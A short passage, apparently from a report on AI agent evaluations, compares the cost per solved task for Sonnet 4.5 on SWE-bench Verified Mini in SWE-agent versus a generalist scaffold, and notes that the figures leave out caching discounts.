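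A scaffold poorly suited to the benchmark can still cost less per solved task. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, Sonnet 4.5 cost $14.88 per solved task in SWE-agent and $7.54 in the generalist scaffold, which solved half as many tasks. These figures leave out the discount for repeated text, so they overstate the cost of long runs.
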